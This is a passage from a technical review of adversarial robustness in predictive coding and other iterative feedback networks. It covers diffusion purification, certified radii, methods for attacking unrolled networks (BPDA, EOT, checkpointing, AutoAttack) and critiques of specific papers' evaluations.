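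$$\|G(r^*)-x\|\le 2\|\delta\|$$

If every image the model can generate within that distance of $x$ shows the same class, and the network labels its own generated images correctly, the attack fails.

So the model must be unable to generate wrong-class images near $x$ or, if it is probabilistic, must give them low probability. The iterations must also find the closest image rather than stop at a local minimum. A blurry model weakens the guarantee. If its best reconstruction of the clean image is a distance $d$ from it, the bound becomes $d+2\|\delta\|$.

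A good generative model does not necessarily meet the requirement on probabilities. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) constructed a counterexample with two classes in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*. Nearly all of class A lies in a thin shell around a ball, with a small share inside the ball. Class B lies almost entirely far away, with a much smaller share inside the ball, so an image there most likely belongs to A. The model fits B perfectly, and its only error is that it spreads A evenly over the ball and shell.

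When there are many dimensions, this mistake barely affects the average fit. With 3,072 dimensions and a shell 1% as thick as the ball's radius, the ball holds about one part in 20 trillion of the total volume. The model therefore assigns almost no probability to A images inside the ball and labels any image there as B. An attacker can flip the label of nearly any class A image by moving it inwards by at most the thickness of the shell. The model also rates the altered image as more probable than the original, so a check for improbable images would not catch it.

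The geometry is contrived, but the team saw a similar failure on photographs. They trained flow models, a type of generative model whose probabilities can be computed exactly, and attacked the classifier together with a detector that rejected improbable images. One attack that used only the models' outputs never succeeded on MNIST digits but always succeeded on CIFAR-10, even though its $L_2$ budget there was only 33/255. The CIFAR-10 models gave blends of two photographs from different classes a higher probability than real photographs, so an attacker could easily move an image towards another class without the detector rejecting it.

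Fetaya and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training objective. The log-probability of an image is in the thousands, and the label contributes only a few units to it. A model can therefore improve on the objective by describing pixels better while learning little about classes. The same concern applies to a predictive coding network whose energy consists mostly of pixel errors.

As for the search, theory offers guarantees once the network starts close to the right answer. Gaikwad (2026), in *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory*, analyses a network that stores binary patterns and recovers them by lowering an energy. The theorem states that recovery succeeds even if an adversary keeps flipping bits during the process. For a memory with cubic interactions and few stored patterns, the adversary may flip up to about one bit in six per sweep, a sweep being one update per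 neuron on average. (The recurrence in the proof sketch is less generous, since it allows up to half the bits to remain wrong while the flipping continues.)

Gaikwad's guarantee requires the starting state to already overlap enough with the correct pattern. In the hybrid network of Tschantz and colleagues, a feedforward pass computes the starting state from the image, so an attacker can influence it. Using the same neutral starting state for every image would remove that influence but require more iterations, and the descent would still depend on the attacked pixels.

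Diffusion models provide a harder test of the projection argument, because they generate far better images than predictive coding networks do. A diffusion model learns to remove noise step by step, and as a defence it "purifies" an image before classification. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moved attacked images farther from the clean originals it was supposed to recover. On CIFAR-10, the average $L_2$ distance from the originals rose from 1.08 to 3.64, or to 2.81 when the purifier had no internal randomness.

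Yet it did give some protection, which Liu and Wei explain by compression. With the model's random draws held fixed, a cloud of slightly different versions of one image shrank from a radius of about 1.00 to 0.24, around a centre some way from the original. Stronger compression went with higher robust accuracy:

| Noise steps added and removed | Remaining share of a small change | Robust accuracy, randomness fixed |
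|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% |

The middle column is the sensitivity derived above, averaged over random changes and measured on the purified image instead of the activities. This average predicted robustness well across these models, but it cannot bound the effect of the worst change. Liu and Wei found that diffusion models mostly preserve changes along the manifold, much as a linear network preserves changes within the span of its patterns.

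At 100 steps, accuracy under PGD was 71.9% when the random draws differed between attack and test, and 23.7% when they were the same. Researchers disagree about whether an attacker should be allowed to know the draws. The lower figure is the more relevant comparison for predictive coding networks because they are mostly deterministic at test time.

### Certified guarantees

A certified radius is a proof that no perturbation smaller than a given size can change the label of a particular image. One way to obtain it is to bound the network's sensitivity everywhere. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) defines the margin $m(x)$ as the gap between the highest class score and the next highest. If the vector of scores moves at most $K$ times as far as the image in the $L_2$ norm, the gap between two scores changes by at most $\sqrt2K\|\delta\|_2$, so the label is safe for

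$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt2\,K}$$

Some feedforward networks have layers designed to keep $K$ small. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that computing a certificate for these networks takes a single forward pass.

The same approach would work for a predictive coding network if its energy had a curvature of at least $\mu$ and a mixed derivative of at most $B$ at every image and setting of the activities. The fixed point could then move at most $B/\mu$ times as far as the image. A linear layer with a penalty on large activities satisfies these conditions. A deep nonlinear generative network generally does not, because an energy with several minima cannot curve upwards everywhere.

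Nobody appears to have published a certified radius derived for a predictive coding network that iterates at test time. The nearest result is for supervised sparse coding, in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, by Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020). Their encoder finds the activities that minimise $\tfrac12\|x-Dz\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$. This is essentially a single layer of Rao and Ballard's model with linear predictions, patterns $D$ and a penalty on absolute instead of squared activities. A linear classifier then reads the activities. The label cannot change under any perturbation with an $L_2$ norm up to

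$$\min\left\{\frac{\tau_s}{2},\ \frac{\rho\sqrt{1-\eta_s}}{c_W}\right\}$$

Here $\tau_s$ measures how far most of the unused patterns are from becoming active, $\rho$ is the classifier's margin, and $c_W$ is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. The constant $\eta_s$ grows as the patterns overlap more. While the perturbation is below $\tau_s/2$, the activities move at most $1/\sqrt{1-\eta_s}$ times as far as the image. This is the same effect as the single neuron's $1/s$ sensitivity, and the gap $\tau_s$ ensures that only a limited set of patterns is involved.

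Sulam and colleagues computed certificates for 200 MNIST test images. The certified radius cannot exceed $\lambda/2$, which was 0.10 in one of their models and 0.15 in the other, for images scaled to a length of at most 1. Increasing $\lambda$ raises this limit but makes the activities a cruder description of the image. The proof also assumes that the encoder has reached the exact minimum, so it does not cover a network stopped after a few iterations. Sulam and colleagues suggest extending the analysis to several layers.

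Randomised smoothing avoids these difficulties because it can certify any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image and takes the most common label, which gives an $L_2$ guarantee that holds with high probability. More noise allows a larger certified radius but lowers accuracy. A predictive coding network could serve as the classifier, and its ability to remove random noise might help. However, it would have to run all its iterations on every noisy copy, and the certificate would apply to the smoothed classifier, not to the feedback network itself.

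## How to attack a network that iterates

An end-to-end attack treats ten iterations of feedback as ten more layers of one deep network and runs PGD on the whole network. Getting a useful gradient back through all those layers is difficult, and a poor gradient leads to gradient masking.

### Unrolling the loop

Let $r_0=g(x)$ be the activities after the first pass and $r_{t+1}=F(r_t,x)$ the result of one iteration. Unrolling replaces the loop with $T$ copies of $F$, stacked one after another. Each step of the attack then has four parts:

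1. Run the first pass and all $T$ iterations on the current version of the image.
2. Compute the loss from the final output.
3. Apply the chain rule backwards through every iteration and the first pass, down to the pixels.
4. Take a PGD step on the image and pull it back inside the budget.

For the third part, let $J_t$ be the Jacobian of iteration $t$, the matrix of derivatives of $F$ with respect to the activities, and let $B_t$ hold its derivatives with respect to the image. Then

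$$\frac{dr_T}{dx}=J_{T-1}\cdots J_0\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}J_{T-1}\cdots J_{t+1}\,B_t$$

The first term of the gradient accounts for the image's influence through the initial guess. The sum accounts for its later influence, which arises because a predictive coding network compares its predictions with the pixels at every iteration. If a defence repeatedly rewrites the image without using the original again, its gradient is only a product of Jacobians.

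In the linear two-pixel network, $J_t=0.5$, $B_t=(0.5,0)$ and $\partial g/\partial x=(1,2)$. After ten iterations, the first term has shrunk to about $0.001\times(1,2)$ and the sum is about $(0.999,0)$, so the total gradient is about $(1,\,0.002)$. An attacker who follows this gradient correctly puts almost all of an $L_2$ budget into the first pixel.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) recommends attacking the full defence directly and adding terms to the loss only if they prove necessary. It also recommends a consistent loss, where a higher value always means a stronger attack. If an attacker adds a term that rewards low prediction error, for instance, the loss may rise for an image that the network reconstructs well but still labels correctly.

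### Vanishing and exploding gradients

After ten iterations, a signal that is halved each time shrinks to about 0.001 of its original size, and one that is doubled each time grows about a thousandfold. An exploding gradient describes the loss accurately only in a tiny region around the image, so a PGD step of 2/255 can land outside it.

A smaller gradient does little harm to a PGD attack by itself, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign or rescales the gradient to a fixed length. The attack suffers when some parts of the gradient shrink much more than others, or when rounding errors are larger than what is left. Even then, a tiny gradient may be accurate. The linear network's gradient at the second pixel is small because the network's settled reading barely depends on that pixel.

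The nonlinear version, whose neuron predicts $(r^2,0)$, behaves differently. With a step size of 0.125, each iteration again halves small deviations around the clean image. After 100 iterations, the gradient of the final reading at the clean image $(1,0)$ is 0.5 for the first pixel and about $10^{-30}$ for the second. An end-to-end attack that starts from the clean image with an $L_2$ budget of 0.6 therefore lowers only the first pixel and fails. But changing the second pixel can push the first guess below zero, and the network then settles on a negative reading.

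| Loss that the attacker uses | Attacked image | First reading | Final reading | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final reading | (0.40, 0) | 0.40 | 0.63 | Correct |
| First reading | (0.73, −0.54) | −0.34 | −0.86 | Wrong |
| First four readings, summed | (0.63, −0.47) | −0.31 | −0.79 | Wrong |

Here a first-pass attack succeeds where an attack using the exact end-to-end gradient fails. The reverse was true in the linear network, so a careful evaluation needs both attacks.

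The last row uses a common remedy, a loss that includes intermediate iterations, to push every stage towards a mistake. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, averaged gradients over the intermediate images of one purification defence for much the same reason. Attacks using this loss should supplement the attack on the final output, because a gradient that disrupts the output of an early iteration may have little effect on a later one.

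Another remedy is to avoid the loop altogether by searching only among images that the defence leaves unchanged. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls this reparameterisation. Against generative feedback, the attacker adjusts the activities $r$ of the generative model until the picture $G(r)$ is within the perturbation budget of the original and gets the wrong label. The model predicts such a picture perfectly, as it did $(0.4,0)$, so there is no error to correct if inference starts at those activities. The attacker still has to test the picture on the complete network, because its first pass may start inference at different activities.

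### Memory and time

To apply the chain rule, a computer normally keeps every intermediate value from the forward run. If one iteration needs 2 gigabytes for a batch of images, 100 iterations need 200 gigabytes, which is more than most graphics processors hold. Developers have often given this as a reason for not running an end-to-end attack.

Checkpointing removes most of the memory problem. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) save only the state between iterations and any random noise the defence used, and keep both in the computer's main memory. They then work backwards through the iterations, loading one saved state at a time, recomputing that iteration, and taking its derivative before discarding the intermediate values. The graphics processor never holds more than one iteration at a time, and the gradient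 remains exact. The method adds roughly one extra forward run.

Approximate gradients can make a defence look much more robust than it is. For one diffusion purifier on CIFAR-10, at $L_\infty$ 8/255, the original evaluation approximated the gradient with the adjoint method and reported 70.64% robust accuracy. Du and colleagues measured 45.69% with full gradients. If full gradients still need too much memory, *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) recommends differentiating through a shortened substitute for the process rather than using the adjoint method.

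Computing time is harder to reduce. If a backward pass takes as long as two forward passes, forty PGD steps through ten iterations take as long as 1,200 forward iterations, or 1,600 with checkpointing, for each image and restart. But as Athalye and colleagues point out, a defence is not more robust just because it takes ten times longer to attack.

### Operations without a useful derivative

Some networks contain operations such as rounding, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, runs the real operation on the forward pass and uses the derivative of a smoother substitute on the backward pass. For rounding, or for a filter that returns nearly the same image, the usual substitute is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. When the team used the substitute on the forward pass too, the attack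 became much weaker or failed completely. Because its gradients are approximate, BPDA also tends to need more attack steps.

Feedback networks can contain such operations in less obvious places. In the network of Huang and colleagues, the sign of the feedback signal decides whether a neuron passes on the positive or the negative part of its input. This switch has no useful derivative. Huang's team said their end-to-end attack was weaker than their first-pass attack because they had to approximate the switch and because the unrolled network was deep.

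Replacing a whole feedback loop with the identity is a much cruder approximation than replacing one rounding step. For example, the two-pixel defence resets the second pixel to 0 and then applies a classifier with weights $(1,2)$. The true gradient is $(1,0)$, but BPDA with the identity gives $(1,2)$. With an $L_2$ budget of 0.6, the BPDA attacker mostly changes the second pixel, which the defence resets, so the classifier's output is still 0.73. Following the exact gradient lowers the output to 0.4, which causes a misclassification.

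Croce and colleagues warn that BPDA can be weaker when a defence runs many iterations, and *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* found that attacks using direct gradients were more effective than BPDA against the purifiers it tested. Developers still rely on BPDA. For example, *PurSAMERE* (2026), which describes a new iterative purifier, uses it for white-box attacks because clipping and an inner optimisation make the exact gradient hard to obtain.

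### Gradient steps missing from the graph

A programming default can spoil an attack on a predictive coding network without warning. Each iteration moves the activities down the gradient of the energy, and programmers often let the software compute that gradient. PyTorch, a widely used framework, treats the result as a constant unless the programmer sets the create_graph option. Without that option, the attack's own gradient ignores how each update depends on the image.

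In the linear two-pixel network, every $J_t$ becomes 1 and every $B_t$ becomes 0, so the supposed end-to-end gradient is $(1,2)$ for any number of iterations, the same as the gradient of the first pass. The attack therefore targets only the first pass, though the experimenter believes it also covers the feedback. The feedback then repairs most of the damage.

An attacker can detect the error by changing one pixel slightly, running the whole network again, and comparing the change in the output with what the gradient predicts. After ten iterations, raising the second pixel by 0.01 changes the reading by about 0.00002, whereas the faulty gradient predicts 0.02.

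The cure is to keep the inner step in the graph. For a step of size $\eta$ down the energy,

$$J_t=I-\eta\,\frac{\partial^2E}{\partial r^2},\qquad B_t=-\eta\,\frac{\partial^2E}{\partial r\,\partial x}$$

so the attacker needs second derivatives of the energy. Software can multiply these matrices by a vector without writing them out in full, which makes the calculation affordable for large networks.

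### Shortcuts at a fixed point

As $T$ grows, the contribution of the first guess fades, and the sum approaches the formula for $dr^*/dx$ at a fixed point. Once the network has settled, an attacker can therefore compute the gradient from that formula. This method, called implicit differentiation, takes the same memory however many iterations the network ran.

A gradient calculated on the assumption that the network has settled is valid only if it has. Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, show how badly such a gradient can otherwise mislead. A deep equilibrium model applies one layer repeatedly until its activities stop changing. They trained one on attacked CIFAR-10 images but allowed it only eight iterations, and it never came close to a fixed point.

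| Test at $L_\infty$ 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 78.24% |
| PGD, 10 steps, implicit gradient | 79.97% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, implicit gradient | 80.10% |
| PGD, 10 steps, gradient through unrolled iterations | 37.07% |
| Square Attack, no gradient | 5.95% |

With the implicit gradient, the attack made the network slightly *more* accurate, and a hundred times as many steps did not help.

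Even at a true fixed point, the formula does not account for jumps to another minimum. In the nonlinear two-pixel network, it gives exactly zero for the second pixel, even though changing that pixel can cause such a jump.

Yang and colleagues also tested a network with 50 iterations and found that attacks were more effective when they targeted the iteration that supplied the label. When the label came from an early iteration, accuracy was 75.25% under the standard attack on the final state but only 12.44% under an attack that used gradients from intermediate states. When the label came from the final output, accuracy was 37.77% under the standard attack and 70.52% under the intermediate one.

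### Randomness

A network that adds noise or begins from a random state gives a slightly different gradient on each run. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over $n$ independent draws of the randomness $\omega$:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[L(f_\omega(x),y)\big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_xL\big(f_{\omega_i}(x),y\big)$$

Averaging over $n$ random draws divides the random error by $\sqrt{n}$, so 20 draws reduce it by a factor of about 4.5 but require 20 times as much computation. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, suggests first fixing the random draw. If the attack still fails, the cause is something other than randomness.

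Randomness can also make an attack look stronger than it is. Suppose a network mislabels a certain image 5% of the time. An attacker who tries 100 variations that don't raise this error rate, classifies each once and stops at the first mistake will almost always report success. Du and colleagues therefore save the attacked images and classify them again, averaging over many new random draws.

### Searching without gradients

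A broken gradient cannot mislead a black-box attack. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) estimates the gradient from pairs of queries. It draws a random pattern $\Delta$ of +1s and −1s, one for each colour value, and computes

$$\hat g=\frac{L(x+c\Delta)-L(x-c\Delta)}{2c}\,\Delta$$

for a small $c$, then averages over many patterns. The estimate is noisy. With 3,072 values and 128 patterns, its cosine similarity to the true gradient is only about 0.2 if the loss is nearly linear, and each estimate requires 256 runs of the whole iterative network.

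Square Attack changes randomly placed square patches of the image and keeps a change if it raises the loss. HopSkipJump needs only the network's predicted label. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original, estimating the boundary's orientation from the labels of nearby points.

Black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries per image, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, and those available when it was published did poorly against randomised networks. The failure of a black-box attack after a few hundred queries is therefore weak evidence of robustness. If the attack finds adversarial images that the gradient attack missed, however, that is strong evidence that the gradient attack overestimated the network's robustness.

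### What AutoAttack adds

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, which is designed to leave the experimenter almost no parameters to set. Its version of PGD starts with steps twice the size of the perturbation budget and halves them when progress stalls, each time restarting from the best image found so far.

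It also uses a second loss. The usual loss, cross-entropy, has almost no gradient once the network gives the correct label a probability near 1, and rounding may then turn that gradient into zeros. Multiplying all the class scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any labels. Feedback might do something similar, since the hybrid network of Tschantz and colleagues became more confident in its label as it iterated. The second loss divides the gap between the scores of the correct class and its nearest rival by the gap between the first- and third-ranked scores, so rescaling doesn't affect it.

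The standard version of AutoAttack gives each gradient attack 100 steps and Square Attack 5,000 queries. The randomised version, which Habibi's team used, averages gradients, and its Square Attack accepts a change only if it helps on average over 20 runs. It also omits the search for the nearest boundary, because a point right on the boundary would flip back with the next random draw. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 deterministic networks, and the difference was more than ten points for 13 of them.

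However, it does not unroll a feedback loop or repair a missing gradient. It uses whatever gradient the program supplies. It can also mislead transfer tests, because it returns the unaltered image when it fails on the source network. Croce and colleagues found that an experimenter who then tries these images on a defended version may be testing that version mostly on clean images. The attacker should transfer the highest-loss image found, whether or not it fooled the source.

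### Checks for gradient masking

A fully informed attack did less damage to the oscillator network than a weaker one, which is one warning sign. For a feedback network, the experimenter should compare the end-to-end attack with first-pass, transfer and black-box attacks, and compare PGD with a single FGSM step. The weakest attack to compare against is random guessing within the perturbation budget. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points per image. If the network withstood the gradient attack, none of these points should fool it.

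Accuracy should also fall steadily as $\varepsilon$ grows and eventually reach zero. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, and an unlimited budget lets the attacker replace the picture with one of another class. An $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, is already enough to turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can beat guessing. If accuracy levels off above zero, this shows that the attack is missing perturbations that would work.

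Strengthening an attack should eventually stop lowering the network's accuracy. If doubling the number of PGD steps still lowers it, the original search had not finished, and the reported accuracy depends on how long the experimenter ran the attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* says that budgets of 8/255 usually require 100 to 1,000 steps, and recommends at least ten random starting points. Restarts are especially important for a network with several minima. In the nonlinear two-pixel example, about 7% of the points within the budget of 0.6 already fool the network, so 50 random starts would almost certainly find one. In 3,072 dimensions, the share could be far too small to find such a point by chance.

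Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned checks of this kind into automatic alarms:

| What went wrong | Alarm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | BPDA |
| Unstable gradient | Tiny random changes to the image shift the loss by 10% or more on average | EOT |
| Lost success | The search passed through a misclassified image but returned another | Return the best image found |
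| Search stopped early | The best loss still improved by 1% or more in the last ten steps | More steps or a different step size |
| Attack ignored the defence | The image fools a substitute network but not the target | Attack the full defence |
| Search got stuck | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

The lost success is a plain programming fault, and the team found it in the PGD code of four popular attack libraries.

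The fifth alarm applies directly to feedback networks. Their designers hope that a first-pass attack will fool the first prediction but not the final one, and they often present this result as proof that feedback works. By Pintor's criterion, it means that the attack targeted the wrong network.

An attack that sets off none of the six alarms may still be too weak, as Pintor and colleagues acknowledge. The end-to-end attack on the nonlinear two-pixel network sets off none of them. Its gradient is stable and nonzero, it converges, and it succeeds once the budget exceeds 0.75, but a budget of about 0.45 is enough to fool the network. Only restarts or a comparison with another attack would reveal the gap.

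### Scoring each image by its worst attack

Once an experimenter has run several attacks, there are two ways to combine them. Let $c_a(x)$ be 1 if the network still labels image $x$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 if not. Over $N$ images,

$$\frac1N\sum_x\min_a c_a(x)\;\le\;\min_a\frac1N\sum_x c_a(x)$$

An image counts as robust only if the network withstands every attack on it, so robust accuracy can be lower than accuracy under the strongest single attack. Suppose a first-pass attack fools the network on 40 of 100 images, an end-to-end attack also fools it on 40, and only 10 images are in both groups. Accuracy is 60% under either attack, but the network withstands both on only 30 images. Robust accuracy is therefore 30%, because a real attacker would try both attacks on each image and keep whichever worked.

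*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that accuracy under the strongest single attack is often very close to per-image robust accuracy, which counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. In one case from Croce and Hein, the two figures were 20.44% and 18.50%. The gap may be wider for feedback networks, because first-pass and end-to-end attacks can push an image in quite different directions, as they do with two pixels. Huang and colleagues reported the lowest average accuracy under any single attack, so their per-image robust accuracy may be lower than that figure but cannot be higher.

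## Tests in which the attacker ignores the feedback network

Ganjidoost and Orchard tested their network, which repairs images before they reach an ordinary classifier, and reported robustness gains of about 82% on MNIST and 65% on CIFAR-10. However, they computed the attacks on the classifier alone, so these figures measure how well the network undoes perturbations designed without regard to the repair step.

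The idea is older than their paper. Orchard and Castricato's "Combatting Adversarial Inputs using a Predictive-Estimator Network" won a conference award in 2017, according to the University of Waterloo's *Best Paper Award at ICONIP* (2017). Ganjidoost and Orchard (2024) followed with a short study limited to MNIST, *How Predictive Coding Rescues Feed-Forward Networks on Adversarial Attacks*.

### The dynamics and the three phases

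Each unit in the network has a value node $v$, which holds its activity, and an error node $\varepsilon$ (here not the perturbation budget). Layer 0 holds the image, and every layer predicts the one below it. With $\sigma$ as the activation function, the nodes follow

$$\tau\frac{d\varepsilon_i}{dt}=v_i-M_i\,\sigma(v_{i+1})-b_i-\xi\varepsilon_i$$

$$\tau\frac{dv_i}{dt}=-\varepsilon_i+\big(W_{i-1}\,\varepsilon_{i-1}\big)\odot\sigma'(v_i)$$

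Here $M_i$ carries predictions down, $W_i$ carries errors up, $b_i$ is a bias, $\tau$ sets the speed and $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. The error node settles at the prediction error divided by $\xi$. The value node changes to reduce its own error and improve its prediction of the layer below.

Training uses a local rule, in which each weight changes according to the activity at its two ends. $M_i$ changes in proportion to $\varepsilon_i\,\sigma(v_{i+1})^\top$, and $W_i$ in proportion to the transpose of that matrix. The difference between $W_i$ and $M_i^\top$ therefore stays constant during training. If it starts small, errors travel up through nearly the same weights that carry predictions down, as in Rao and Ballard's model.

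The test has three phases:

1. The classifier reads the attacked image. The experimenters keep only attacks that fool it, so its accuracy on them is 0%.
2. They clamp layer 0 to the attacked image, let the network settle, and record the network's own label.
3. They release layer 0, let the network settle again, and give the altered image to the classifier.

In the third phase nothing lies below the pixels, so each pixel changes until its error is zero. The errors in the layers above then vanish too, and the fully settled image is the one the top layer generates. If the top layer holds only ten class activities, such images vary in at most ten dimensions, and the classifier's second label should mostly repeat the network's own. In the MNIST study, however, the classifiers were more accurate than the network. The network labelled 76% of the attacked images correctly, and a fully connected classifier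 labelled 83% of the repaired ones correctly. For a convolutional classifier the figures were 74% and 95%. The repaired digits apparently kept some detail that the network's own label did not capture, perhaps because the network had not fully settled.

### What the success rates count

| Test | Network's own clean accuracy | Successful attacks undone |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, short study | 76.82% | 83% and 95% |
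| MNIST, main study | 74.22% | 81% and 84% |
| CIFAR-10, main study | 22.59% | 48% and 83% |

The reported gains of 82% and 65% appear to be the averages of the paired figures in the last two rows. They are not robust accuracies, and three features of the design make them hard to compare with the 74% to 75% robust accuracy that adversarial training achieves on CIFAR-10.

The feedback network is a poor classifier. In the short study its clean accuracy was 76.82%, while the two classifiers it protected had 92.8% and 96.94%. On CIFAR-10 it classifies fewer than one image in four correctly, compared with one in ten for guessing. A defence that depends on its predictions can't be much use on that dataset, because they are usually wrong.

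This problem doesn't show in the main results because they cover only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. A defender can't select images this way without knowing their labels. Ganjidoost and Orchard tabulate the misclassified images separately, and on CIFAR-10 they outnumber the correctly classified ones by more than three to one. If the repair undoes a share $a$ of attacks on correctly classified images, which is the headline figure, and a share $b$ on the rest, the overall share is roughly $0.23a+0.77b$, assuming attacks succeed equally often on both groups.

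The selection also affects how to interpret the second phase. The network had classified all of these images correctly before the attack, so its 76% accuracy in the short study means that perturbations designed to fool a different model changed its label in about a quarter of cases.

The 83% in the short study is a share of attacks, not images. The experimenters tried to get each digit classified as each of the nine wrong labels, and collected 13,658 successful attacks on the fully connected classifier. Under the per-image standard for robust accuracy, the defence fails on a digit if it fails to repair even one of these attacks. The share of digits it protects could therefore be well below 83%.

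### Why the type of attack matters

The main study used four attacks: FGSM, PGD, BIM (the basic iterative method, essentially PGD without the random start) and Carlini–Wagner. The repair worked far better against Carlini–Wagner than against the other three, a weakness that Ganjidoost and Orchard acknowledge in their discussion of future work.

The attacks' objectives may explain this. FGSM, BIM and PGD raise the loss as far as they can within a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. Carlini–Wagner minimises the perturbation needed to change the label, so in its usual setting the image ends up only just across the decision boundary. Even a mild alteration, such as the Gaussian blur that Ganjidoost and Orchard used for comparison, may be enough to push it back.

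The two-pixel example shows the same contrast. The classifier has weights $(1,2)$, a reading below 0.5 is an error, and the repair resets the second pixel to 0. The smallest $L_2$ perturbation that brings the clean image $(1,0)$ to the boundary produces $(0.9,-0.2)$. The repair changes this to $(0.9,0)$, which raises the reading to 0.9. FGSM with a budget of 0.75 produces $(0.25,-0.75)$, which the repair changes to $(0.25,0)$. The reading is then 0.25, which is still an error even though the repair completely undid the change to the second pixel.

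Ganjidoost and Orchard also used a budget of 0.75, but they do not state its scale, which determines how hard the test is. On pixel values from 0 to 1, an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.75 is large enough to turn every image grey, so no defence could pass. On values from 0 to 255, it is less than one intensity level and about a tenth of the usual budget. If it refers to the $L_2$ norm on values from 0 to 1, it is one and a half times the usual budget for CIFAR-10. The poor results against PGD could therefore mean either that the test was impossible or that the defence failed badly on an easy test.

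### What an adaptive attack would need

An attacker who knows about the repair would attack the whole pipeline. Let $C(x)$ be the activities at the end of the clamped phase, $R(x,h)$ the image that emerges when the network is released with pixels $x$ and activities $h$, and $f$ the classifier. The attacker then solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\Big(f\big(R(x+\delta,\,C(x+\delta))\big),\,y\Big)$$

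where $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The image affects the result by two routes, as the starting point for the released pixels and through the activities that formed while the pixels were clamped:

$$\frac{d\hat x}{dx}=\frac{\partial R}{\partial x}+\frac{\partial R}{\partial h}\,\frac{dC}{dx}$$

where $\hat x$ is the repaired image. An attack that unrolls only the released phase and treats the activities as constants would miss the second term.

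The local learning rule offers no protection here. The developer used it to find the weights, but the equations that run at test time are differentiable whenever $\sigma$ is, so the attacker can backpropagate through them. The main obstacle is that a computer simulates these equations in many small time steps, and the attacker has to unroll all of them in both phases. Checkpointing would keep the memory manageable, and running Square Attack on the full pipeline would provide a cross-check.

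The attacker can also target the predictive coding network directly, by searching for a perturbation that makes it settle on the wrong class. The released pixels then drift towards a picture of that class. Perturbations designed for another model already do this about a quarter of the time on MNIST, so perturbations designed for this network would probably succeed far more often.

A full evaluation should also run the repair on clean images and report the classifier's accuracy on them. The defender has to repair every image, and a network that classifies 22.59% of CIFAR-10 images correctly may damage many of the clean ones.

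### Robustness from training alone

Other researchers claim that training a network by predictive coding instead of backpropagation produces more robust weights, whatever happens at test time. Most of these networks are discriminative, so iterating at test time changes nothing and a standard attack is a fair test. *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2025) uses the same fact to switch a single network between the two training methods.

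The most extensive tests are on graphs, not images. *Robust Graph Representation Learning via Predictive Coding* (Byiringiro, Salvatori and Lukasiewicz, 2022) describes graph networks trained to classify scientific papers from their contents and citation links. The attacker changes the links or the features of a paper. Predictions run upwards from the features, and the team compares 12 and 36 inference steps during training.

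Their main attack on trained networks, Nettack, computes its changes on a substitute model trained on the same data, without using the target's weights. The team attacked 1,000 papers with one to five changes each. For each number of changes, they multiplied the accuracy by that number, then added the results, for a maximum score of 15.

| Citation data | Ordinary network | Robust-GCN | Predictive coding |
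|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 2.05 | 2.79 | 3.26 |
| CiteSeer | 1.98 | 2.02 | 2.73 |
| PubMed | 1.14 | 1.48 | 4.21 |

Robust-GCN is a network designed to resist such attacks. Predictive coding did best throughout, but even its highest score corresponds to a weighted accuracy of only 28%. The scores for the other two networks come from an earlier paper by a different group, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

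A second attack, FGA, adapts the fast gradient sign method to graphs. It is unclear from the description of the test whether the gradients came from the target or from a substitute. Under this attack, predictive coding lost most of its advantage on CORA. With one change, accuracy was 78.32% for predictive coding and 73.0% for the ordinary network. With three changes it was 42.32% and 42.42%, and with five, 27.28% and 26.92%. The standard deviations were around five points. On CiteSeer, predictive coding kept a lead of two to five points, also within the spread of the results.

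Byiringiro and colleagues also looked closely at a few dozen papers, and the results depended on details of training. When the attacker changed 30 features, the ordinary network misclassified about 70% of the papers and the predictive coding network less than 30%. When the attacker changed both features and links, five changes made both the ordinary network and the predictive coding network trained with 12 inference steps fail on nearly every paper. The version trained with 36 steps was more robust. Against indirect attacks, which alter a paper's neighbours, training with fewer steps tended to work better.

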